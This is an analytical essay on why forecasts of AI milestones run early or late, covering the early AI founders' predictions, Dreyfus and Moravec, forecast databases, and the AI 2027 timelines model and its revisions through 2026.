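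Most research lies in between, and a project can move from one end toward the other. Chemists looking for a drug can choose among thousands of molecules. Once they have picked one and started trials in patients, it has to be safe, effective and possible to manufacture, and failing any of these requirements sends them back to the start. A surprise may well save time before they choose a molecule, but afterward it will mostly cause delays.

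A forecaster can allow for shortcuts without knowing what they are. Suppose a planned route has a median of 10 years and σ = 0.5, and treat all the other routes together as a single alternative with a median of 30 years and σ = 1.5. The alternative's median is much later, but its date is also much less certain.

| | Planned route alone | Whichever route finishes first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a solution within 5 years | 8% | 19% |
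| Median | 10 years | 8.5 years |
| Chance of taking over 20 years | 8% | 5% |

The rival route barely changes the median, but it more than doubles the chance of a very early solution. Adding a margin for unforeseen steps to the planned route would make the forecast in the first column later, but it would not change the rival's 12 percent chance of finishing within five years. A forecast with a margin only on the late side would miss this chance of an early solution. In a field where many people are free to try their own approach, such a forecast would most often be wrong at the early end of the range.

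## Does this explain why early AI schedules were missed?

The founders of artificial intelligence had never built anything like the machines they were forecasting, whereas students who forecast when they will finish an essay have written essays before. Several of the founders gave dates anyway, and enough time has passed to check them.

McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues proposed the summer workshop at Dartmouth College that launched the field of AI. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (August 1955), they asked for ten people for two months. They expected a "significant advance" on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language, form abstractions and improve themselves.

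Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had helped write a program that proved theorems in logic, were bolder. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), the text of a talk Simon gave in November 1957, made four predictions for the next ten years. The table adds two forecasts quoted in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's critique for the RAND Corporation. The last two forecasts in the table come from *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016), for which Luke Muehlhauser of the Open Philanthropy Project looked up the original wording.

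| Who and when | Milestone | Due | What happened | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy, Minsky and others, 1955 | A significant advance on one or more problems | Summer 1956 | No agreed test | – |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 | 4.0 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 1967 | 1996 or 2026 | 3.9 or 6.9 |
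| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Critics accept computer music as having considerable aesthetic value | 1967 | No agreed test | – |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Most theories in psychology are computer programs or statements about them | 1967 | Not reached | Over 6.9 |
| Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, 1959 | A reliable and versatile print reader | 1964 | 1976 | 3.4 |
| Herbert Gelernter, 1960 | Machines prove interesting theorems in number theory | 1963 | No clear case before the 2020s | About 20 |
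| Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any work that a man can do | 1980 | Not reached | Over 3.3 |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | Few parts of intellect remain outside the machine's realm | Within a generation, about 1997 | Arguably 2026 | About 2 |

Some of these entries depend on how strictly one reads the milestone. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s. But Simon and Newell had said "discover and prove", and a person had thought of the conjecture. The counterexample to the unit-distance conjecture in May 2026 is closer to a discovery, since most mathematicians expected the conjecture to be true. The music forecast cannot be dated because, according to the extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), Simon said in the same talk that a competent judge already found one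 computer's music aesthetically interesting.

Simon's forecast about work is usually dated to 1965, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960 and thinks people exaggerate it. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that involve working on rough ground or dealing with customers face to face. Minsky's forecast may just have come true, depending on how many parts of intellect count as "few".

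The ratios of actual to forecast time are not comparable. By 2026, a 30-year forecast made in 1967 could not have a ratio above 2, however wrong it was, whereas a three-year forecast made in 1960 could reach 22.

### All late, but not all at once

If skewed durations were the only problem and the forecasters gave honest medians, about half the milestones should have come early and a few very late. All seven with a usable date came late, which would have a 1 in 128 chance if the forecasts were independent. Gelernter's forecast alone is also hard to explain by skew, because a lognormal duration with σ = 1 has only about a 1 in 700 chance of being at least 20 times the median.

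Skew explains the missed schedules better if the forecasters gave the most likely time instead of the median. In the ten-step example, 84 percent of steps took longer than the most likely time, so seven forecasts in a row would have a 30 percent chance of all being too short. The chance of a step taking at least twenty times the most likely time, which is about seven times the median, is about 1 in 40. Nobody recorded whether these researchers meant the most likely time or the median.

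If forecasts leave out steps, nearly every milestone should come late, by very different factors, and the table shows this pattern. Dreyfus describes how this happened in machine translation. Programmers quickly built mechanical dictionaries that converted a text word by word, and many thought a working system was close. Bar-Hillel wrote that they had solved many problems, but only the simplest ones. After five government agencies had spent about $16 million, the problem of choosing the right meaning from context was still unsolved.

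Milestones delayed by a shared cause, such as too little computing power, should all be late and then be reached close together. These were reached in 1976, the late 1990s and the 2020s, and two have not been reached yet, so no single cause delayed them all until the same moment. But fluent use of language and research-level mathematics did arrive within a few years of each other, after researchers had trained very large neural networks, so a shared cause seems to have delayed those two.

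Seven forecasts are too few to settle the matter, and Simon made or co-authored four of them. If they all followed from one belief, that the methods behind his logic program would extend to most kinds of thinking, then the seven count as perhaps two or three independent observations. The explanations also overlap, because a single missing method can delay many tasks.

### Moravec's argument from computing power

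Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, thought AI had progressed slowly mainly because its computers were too slow. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he estimated that a computer would need about a billion calculations a second to match the image processing in a human retina. He calculated that the whole brain was about 10,000 times as large, so matching it would take about ten trillion calculations a second. He then extended the trend in computer speed to find when computers would reach that figure. The wiki *Timeline of AI timelines* lists the result as 2010.

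Moravec added later that the power available to a typical AI project stayed at about a million instructions a second from 1960 to 1990. Computers became cheaper, but researchers used the savings to get more machines instead of faster ones. If he was right, researchers in 1985 were attempting tasks that needed thousands of times more power than they had, and better ideas would not have helped much.

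His argument allows the milestones to be reached decades apart. If one task needs a million times more computation than another, and computer power doubles every 18 months, the harder task would be solved about 30 years after the easier one, even though both depend on the same trend. A spread of dates is therefore weaker evidence against a shared cause than it seems.

AI's founders would have disagreed with Moravec, who saw faster hardware as a step missing from their plan. McCarthy and colleagues wrote in 1955 that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity" but the inability to write programs that used it well. In 1961 Minsky doubted that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, but he still thought it possible. According to Muehlhauser, a Samsung phone from 2015 is about 2.9 million times faster than the 704.

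Moravec's own forecast was also too early. The fastest supercomputer passed ten trillion calculations a second by 2002, before the date he gave, and no machine with human-level intelligence followed. His estimate covers the computing power needed to run a mind but not to create one. A computer of that speed would take about 1.6 million years to carry out the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations used to train Grok 4.

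Chess is his best case. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, and earlier computers were far too slow for that.

### Dreyfus and the first-step fallacy

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus reviewed game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and in most of them he found striking early success on simple tasks, followed by diminishing returns. He thought researchers were wrong to treat each success as a point on a continuous line that led to human intelligence. By that standard, he wrote, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward reaching the moon. He later called this mistake the *first-step fallacy*, a name he credited to Bar-Hillel.

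Chess was one of his main examples. In 1958 Simon, Newell and their colleague J. C. Shaw wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would give the power needed to fulfil the theorem and music forecasts. Their chess program was among the successes behind this confidence, but in October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves.

Dreyfus attributed the stall to a difference between how people and machines think. In his account, a chess player first uses a vague sense of the whole position to notice a promising area of the board, and only then works through particular moves. Newell and his colleagues estimated that a person considers fewer than 100 positions per move. Dreyfus argued that a machine can only work through moves, and their number grows exponentially. He concluded that major progress on chess, translation and the recognition of varied patterns would need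 "computers of an entirely different sort".

Dreyfus was right about the stall in AI progress. Bar-Hillel had already revised a colleague's two-year forecast for print-reading machines to five years, and that was still too short. Muehlhauser expected to find Dreyfus unconvincing but was impressed by how much he had understood in 1965. Computer scientists at the time mostly ignored or attacked him. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked the suggestion that a computer could not move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong.

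Dreyfus's conclusion about digital computers has not held up. Chess programmers kept extending the search, which he had thought hopeless, and with better programs and much faster hardware a machine eventually beat the champion without a person's sense of the board. The early chess programs turned out to be on the right path, though Simon and Newell had hoped to get there by imitating human players.

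The systems that now translate and recognize images came from a different school of early AI than the one Simon and Newell led. An essay by Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart describes both schools. Simon and Newell's used logic and took problem solving as its model of intelligence, while the other used statistics, took learning as its model and simulated the interactions of neurons. Claude Shannon, one of the four who proposed the Dartmouth workshop, speculated in 1961 about a machine in which no single component has a simple job of its own. This fairly describes a neural network, although today's networks run on digital chips. Muehlhauser defends Hubert Dreyfus on this point by noting that he often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the methods of the 1960s.

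Dreyfus ended by remarking that people did eventually make gold from lead, but only after they had given up alchemy for chemistry and then nuclear physics. His argument is a good reason to distrust a date based on early success with one method. But it doesn't show when a better method would arrive, so a reader in 1965 could not have used it to judge whether machine translation was 20 years away or 200.

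### Armstrong and Sotala's collection of forecasts

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to look beyond a few famous examples by using a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

| | Forecasts | Put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead |
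|---|---|---|
| Labeled expert | 62 | 21 (34%) |
| Labeled non-expert | 33 | 13 (39%) |

Fifteen of the forecasts had already failed, and the waits they predicted were distributed in much the same way. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than amateurs and that current forecasts probably contained the same errors as the failed ones. They also tested the idea that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, but rejected it because only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

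The comparison with amateurs was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The column they had used recorded whether a forecast rested on expert authority, as opposed to, say, a model or an argument. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error, and Armstrong sorted the forecasts again:

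| Forecaster | 10 to 25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups clearly differ, but we can't tell from this which is more accurate. People who work on AGI probably chose it partly because they thought it was near.

AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* finds only weak evidence that forecasters tend to predict AI in "about 20 years", and little sign that any bias causes this. A forecaster could also give that answer every year and be consistent. If the hazard rate is constant at 3.5 percent a year, the median wait is always 20 years, whether the year is 1960 or 2012. AI would have a 16 percent chance of still not having arrived after those 52 years, so its absence doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly.

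Most of the forecasts also have not failed yet. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* uses a cleaned version of the database and puts the median year by which forecasters thought human-level AI more likely than not at 2037. The 15 failures in the original database had to be forecasts that were too early, because no other kind could have failed by 2012.

Armstrong and Sotala also separated progress that needs hard work, which people forecast fairly well, from progress that needs insight, which they forecast badly. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, which seemed to them unlikely to be proved soon because it was so old. It was proved 14 years later, in November 2026. The chance of a proof within 14 years was 8 percent under Laplace's rule.

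### The forecasts that nobody quotes

Like the list of self-driving forecasts, the table above is a biased sample, because people mostly remember the bold failures. Some of these forecasts may also have been less bold than reported. A much-quoted *Life* magazine article, Darrach (1970), reports that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser finds plain errors elsewhere in the article, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

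I. J. Good gave his forecast in a better form than most. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. This kind of range suits a skewed duration because it leaves more room on the late side. He also made the guess conditional on success within a century, which he thought only more likely than not, but people who cite the 20 years usually drop that condition. By 1970 he had moved his date to about 1994, give or take ten years.

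Other researchers were more cautious. Shannon wrote in 1963 that he did not expect spectacular results from simulated nerve networks within a decade or two, unless neurophysiology made a breakthrough. In 1961 he had correctly predicted that electronic circuits would shrink dramatically within ten years, a forecast that histories of AI optimism rarely quote. He also warned that predictions about technology are more often too conservative than too optimistic, because people extend a straight line while science grows exponentially. In the press, Burck (1964) wrote in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?* of the "colossal job that remains to be done". Most early papers in the field gave no date, and Muehlhauser suspects that sceptics had less reason to write one down.

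The best check on this bias is a survey that the computer scientist Donald Michie published in 1973, because all the respondents answered the same question, whether or not they had something striking to say. They worked in or near machine intelligence, and were asked when they expected computers with adult human intelligence. About 27 percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent said more than 50 years.

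AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* counts 63 survey respondents, compared with only eleven other forecasts from before 1980 in the database. The small group of public forecasts was much more optimistic. The six earliest in the cleaned version of the database all gave waits shorter than the median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6 percent of the time (AI Impacts 2015). Armstrong's method turned a survey into a single entry, so the 63 respondents counted for no more than one optimistic forecaster.

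The survey's median forecast for human-level AI was 50 years, or about 2022. The question offered only five answers, so some people who would have said 35 years may have rounded up. Even so, if human-level AI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the overrun ratio for that median is about 1.1, compared with 4 for the chess forecast.

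## What follows for present forecasts of AI milestones?

Early AI forecasters mostly gave only a date, so nobody can check which step they underestimated. Some current forecasters publish the steps behind their date, with a range for each one. The best-known example is the forecast behind *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems automate coding, then AI research, and become superintelligent by the end of 2027.

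They later added a note explaining that 2027 was their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely date in a right-skewed forecast usually comes before the median, as with the morning drives, so many readers thought the scenario's forecast was earlier than its authors intended.

### The gaps after the benchmark

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when an AI company would have a *superhuman coder*, a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. Their exact definition requires that the company could use 5 percent of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of the system as it has research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as the best of them. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed separate estimates.

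Lifland's preferred method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI engineering tasks that METR had people attempt for up to eight hours. The benchmark is saturated when an AI system scores about as well as the best human would. Lifland and Jurkovic then listed what such a system still could not do, and estimated how long AI developers would need to close each gap.

| What is still missing | Lifland | Lifland's 80% range | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
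|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 2 to 144 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 0.5 to 18 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions, with no tests supplied | 6 | 0.8 to 45 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that depend on each other | 1.4 | 0.5 to 4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The specialized projects of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.5 to 6 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Superhuman speed at low cost | 6.9 | 1 to 48 | 6 | 13.5 |
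| Anything not on this list | 5.5 | 1 to 30 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | | 32.6 | 74.6 |

*Median estimates, in months of AI progress at the pace of 2024*

They avoided the mistake of adding the medians. They simulated the first gap separately, treated the other six as lognormal, and drew the sizes of all seven with a correlation of 0.7. Lifland's ranges imply a σ between about 0.8 and 1.6 for the lognormal gaps, similar to the values Bernhardsson assumed for ordinary and research-like projects. If we treat the first gap as lognormal too, Lifland's total has a median of roughly 50 months and a mean of over 100.

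The calendar wait is shorter because better AI should speed up the research that closes the remaining gaps. Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast, and that the speedup would grow gradually before then. The simulation gave Lifland a median of December 2028, with an 80 percent range from December 2025 to after 2050. Jurkovic's median was 2027 and FutureSearch's was 2032.

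Much of the disagreement is about the gaps between saturating RE-Bench and reaching a superhuman coder. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027 Not So Fast* roughly accepts the saturation date but argues that a system that has saturated the benchmark may still be very far from a superhuman coder that a company could use.

### An allowance for the unknown

The last gap in the table is an allowance for hidden subproblems, which most plans lack. Lifland's allowance adds 5.5 months, or 15 percent, to 37 months of listed work. Under the earlier formula for plans, this implies that the list covers 87 percent of the necessary work. Lifland and Jurkovic give no reasoning for the size of the allowance, and FutureSearch's figure is nearly three times as large.

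Steve Newman objected to the scenario's milestones in general. He cited Hofstadter's law, the joke that a job always takes longer than you expect, even if you allow for the law. He argued that building superintelligence would be an extremely complex project, and that a forecast that breaks it into a few simple milestones is likely to miss a lot. *Comments on AI 2027* similarly objects that forecasters discover more gaps once AI has closed the ones on their list. One commenter there partly agrees and cites chess, which people once thought a machine could master only if it had general intelligence.

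Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, accepted part of Newman's argument. He said that Hofstadter's law is basically the planning fallacy and that forecasters whose method resembles planning probably have a bias to correct. He wanted to think more about how closely his team's method resembled planning.

Another of the model's authors gave the law less weight because it would have made his own past forecasts worse. Three years earlier, his median for artificial general intelligence was around 2060, and by 2025 it was about 2031. This is a fair point, but it compares two forecasts of an event that had not happened.

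A third reply was that the law cancels out of the speedups. If hidden work doubles the time a research project takes, both for people working alone and for people helped by AI, the ratio between their times stays the same. The law still applies to the estimates of how long people would need without AI help, which are the part of the forecast most like a plan. Newman added that companies might also be slow to adopt a new system throughout their work.

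Newman also thinks forecasters set the target too low. In Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, he compares two of his own projects. He and two friends built the first version of what became Google Docs in four months, fixing problems as they came up. His next company spent ten years and about 100 person-years on a system for analyzing log data. That project needed skills he had not had before, such as spotting one change that would prevent a whole class of faults. He concludes that AI will not have automated software engineering until it can lead projects of that size.

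He turned this into a date by extrapolating METR's time horizon. Going from two hours to 100 person-years takes about 16 doublings. At seven months per doubling, AI would reach 100 person-years around the start of 2035, and would need perhaps a few more years to become reliable. At four months per doubling, it would reach 100 person-years in the early 2030s.

Lifland was at least as unsure of the target. In a simpler model that also extrapolated the time horizon, he set the target at ten years, with an 80 percent range from one month to 1,200 years. The top of that range is 14,400 times the bottom, but at 4.5 months per doubling, the horizon would grow from one to the other in only about five years. As described earlier, exponential growth shrinks uncertainty about difficulty, provided that the growth continues.

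### What the critics found in the code

In 2025 a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym published a long critique of the model. One of its targets was a curve to which Lifland and Jurkovic had given a weight of 40 to 45 percent. Its first doubling of the time horizon takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The doublings therefore add up to a finite total:

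4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

In the model, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, no matter how short it was at the start. When a reader changed the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026, though the median moved to 2035.

The physicist also fitted two different curves to METR's 11 data points. Both matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Hisano and Sornette had the same trouble choosing a distribution for their conjectures. Lifland and Jurkovic had drawn a curve through past RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used a saturation date they had chosen by judgment instead.

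The forecasters paid the physicist a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. They agreed that a graph they had shared widely did not represent the model's typical output, and that they could plausibly drop RE-Bench from the model. They defended using judgment where no data existed, called the model the least bad one available, and still thought a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility.

The critique shows that the date came mostly from the authors' judgment. That makes the forecast less certain, but it doesn't imply that it is too early, because a badly justified curve can err in either direction. Lifland and Jurkovic did find that their code overstated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder, which made the median about nine months too early. For example, if the speedup was 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end, the code used 3.06 at the halfway point instead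 of 1.87.

### Later, then earlier, then much earlier

The forecast has changed several times, in both directions. In May 2025 Lifland moved the model's median from December 2028 to March 2030, mainly by giving more weight to diminishing returns in software research, and larger changes followed.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 |
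| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 |

*Dates include each forecaster's own adjustments to the model*

An automated coder is slightly weaker than a superhuman coder. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. A superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone because it must also replace the best human researchers.

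In December 2025, the *AI Futures Model*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's old model had. The main change was a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated, and the group had learned little new about AI itself.

Lifland had moved the old model's median from December 2028 to 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes, and was glad he had. He made a smaller adjustment to the new model for the same reason, and another for a possible shortage of training data, and arrived at mid-2032.

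In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved its forecast dates one and a half to two years earlier. New AI models had continued the fast trend in time horizons, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and lowered the time horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to one. At four months per doubling, the lower requirement alone moves the date about six months earlier.

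In November 2026, METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been below 4 percent even in the most aggressive version of their model. They now all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

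Lifland and colleagues checked the date in several ways. Extending recent trends linearly or exponentially gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. When they kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027, and it moved later when they also required the speedup to have been only 1.2 in May. These checks are not independent, because most rely on data from Anthropic and all extrapolate a very recent acceleration. They published quickly and warned that their modeling might contain errors.

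In December 2025, the forecasters corrected the model's speedup from AI more than any other part, cutting it because they thought they had overstated it. In November 2026, the speedup surprised them, and they thought the new model had understated it.

If the planning fallacy dominated these forecasts, most revisions would move the date later as forecasters discovered work they hadn't anticipated. The first two of the four revisions moved it later, and the last two moved it earlier. But none of these milestones has been reached, so we can't yet tell from the revisions whether the forecasts were too early or too late.

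### What would a forecaster who simply added delay have got right?

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). They raised the estimate to about 75 percent in July.

| Prediction for 2025 | Scenario | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, by the middle of the year | 85% | 74.5% |
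| An AI company is valued at $500 billion | June | October |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |

A forecaster who stretched the scenario's whole schedule by a third to a half would have been more accurate on average. The longer schedule would have been right about the software benchmark and the valuation, but too cautious about revenue. For time horizons, the result depends on which prediction is used. Progress ran at 66 percent of the pace in the graph the authors had shared, but slightly faster than in a typical simulation that reached a superhuman coder on the scenario's schedule.

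The same rule does less well on the model's main date. In April 2025 Lifland's model gave a median wait of 44 months, which put the milestone in December 2028. Multiplying the wait by 1.5 moves the date to October 2030, and doubling it gives August 2032. In December 2025 the doubled wait would have looked very accurate, because the forecasters' new model also gave 2032. But by November 2026 the same forecasters expected a harder milestone in 2027. If they are right, the original date was already too late, and lengthening the wait increased the error.

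Adding delay to a forecast corrects for steps that the planner left out, but not for an error in the pace of the whole process, and changes in the pace caused most of these revisions. The pace also determines how much delay a forgotten step adds. A step that would take 12 months at the historical pace takes about 7 months at 1.7 times that pace, and 4 months at three times. Forecasters who added a fixed number of months to every date would overcorrect if research accelerated and undercorrect if it slowed.

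### Forecasts that were too cautious

In *AI wasn't overhyped*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, made the largest errors. AI experts were closer but still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Lifland and Kokotajlo describe more mixed errors in a survey of forecasts for 2025. Respondents underestimated the combined revenue of the companies trying to build AGI by about a factor of two, but overestimated the best score on SWE-bench Verified, expecting 88 percent when the actual result was 81.

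Todd's result is strong evidence against adding a margin to every AI forecast. But forecasts that come due within 18 months are mostly about numbers already being tracked, such as scores and revenue. Todd's sample contains few milestones of the kind that ran latest in earlier sections, because those take longer to settle. Company leaders were the only group too optimistic overall, and they also have the strongest reason to plan from a system's steps, because they are building it.

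Caution can itself make a forecast wrong. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated the computing power needed to train an AI that matched human abilities, using biological comparisons such as the computation done by a human brain. Cotra then calculated when developers could afford it and got a median date in the 2050s. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, thinks that date was about twenty years too late, as he writes in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

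Alexander thinks most of the structure has held up, and that one number did most of the damage. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 3. With smaller errors elsewhere, effective computing power grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Suppose developers needed a trillion times more effective computing power than in 2020, which is the rough size of the distance Alexander describes:

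years needed = 12 / log₁₀(yearly growth)

This takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth and about 12 at 10.7-fold. The real model was more complicated, but this simple version shows how an error that looks small in any one year can move the date by a decade.

Cotra's main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain each year. Cotra assumed slower progress for a system with human-level abilities, because researchers could not work directly on a target that nobody had reached and might have to solve several separate problems to get there. These reasons were sensible, much like Newman's, but the slower rate moved the estimate further from the truth. In the simple version above, it adds between three and four years.

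Alexander's verdict also depends on present forecasts, since human-level AI has not arrived. It is stronger evidence that Cotra underestimated the pace of algorithmic progress, which researchers have measured, than that her forecast of the 2050s is wrong.

### Work that is still hard

Other evidence from late 2026 suggests that large gaps remain. Epoch AI (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra did clearly worse than Claude Fable 5.2, although they scored nearly the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models tended to stay with their first attempt, reuse existing ideas and miss the most important findings.

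A model can be good at most parts of a task and still rarely complete the whole task to a professional standard. If a report had to meet ten independent requirements and a model met each one 80 percent of the time, the model would meet all ten 11 percent of the time. Epoch AI's tasks may not work this way. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analyzing a data center, so the models were not uniformly weak.

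In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that AI performs much better on tasks whose results are easy to verify than on open-ended ones, and that the gap is widening. One likely reason is that a system can try an easily checked task repeatedly, both in training and in use, and keep only what works. Kapoor et al. also think that AI's effects will be limited more by how slowly people and organizations change than by what AI can do.

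People who expect rapid progress report a similar divide. Redwood Research's 2026 update, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, raises the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to just under 30. It also predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will manage software tasks that would take people years to decades, provided that the tasks are easy to check and need few new ideas. Newman's extrapolation from two hours would give less than a working week by then, even with the faster doubling time. He may still be right about large projects that are hard to check, the kind he describes.

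Lifland and Jurkovic included this gap in their list, under vague instructions and missing tests. Lifland gave it 6 months and FutureSearch gave it 18. If a superhuman coder arrives late because of open-ended work, the forecast will have underestimated a gap it already listed, so listing more gaps would not have prevented the error.

### Three kinds of milestone

These results look contradictory only if all AI milestones are the same kind of event. Three kinds behave differently.

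| Kind of milestone | Example | What it requires | Do earlier sections predict lateness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score on a fixed test | 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Progress on many separate questions | No |
| A proof of a particular conjecture | P versus NP | One correct argument, from anyone | No, but the date is very uncertain |
| A system that works unattended everywhere | A car that can drive anywhere | Every requirement met at once | Yes |

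A benchmark score adds up results on many questions, so one extremely hard question barely affects it. Lucky and unlucky cases partly cancel, which makes the score fairly predictable from trends in computing power and algorithms. The remaining errors come mainly from misjudging the pace of these trends, and they can make a forecast too early or too late. The hardest questions can keep a score below 100 percent for a long time, so a forecast of a perfect score belongs with the third kind.

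A proof can come early even if most researchers' own plans run late, because only one route has to succeed. Growing effort also brings it forward. Forecasting how many of 68 conjectures AI will solve by a given date is much easier than forecasting when it will solve a particular one.

One missing ability is enough to delay a system that must work unattended everywhere, such as a self-driving car. Automating a job is similar if the employer still needs a person until the machine can do all of the work. This may partly explain why AI researchers in the AI Impacts surveys forecast the automation of every job so much later than the automation of every task.

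The superhuman AI researcher that Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027 is a milestone of the third kind, because it requires that a company prefer to work without any human researchers. But their main evidence is a speedup of 1.7 times, and a speedup can grow while people still do part of the work. If people do a tenth of the research at their old speed and AI does the rest almost instantly, the laboratory works about ten times as fast but has not reached the milestone. A forecast of very fast AI progress could therefore come true on time while the forecast of a laboratory without human researchers runs late, just as Waymo carries passengers in cars that cannot yet drive everywhere.
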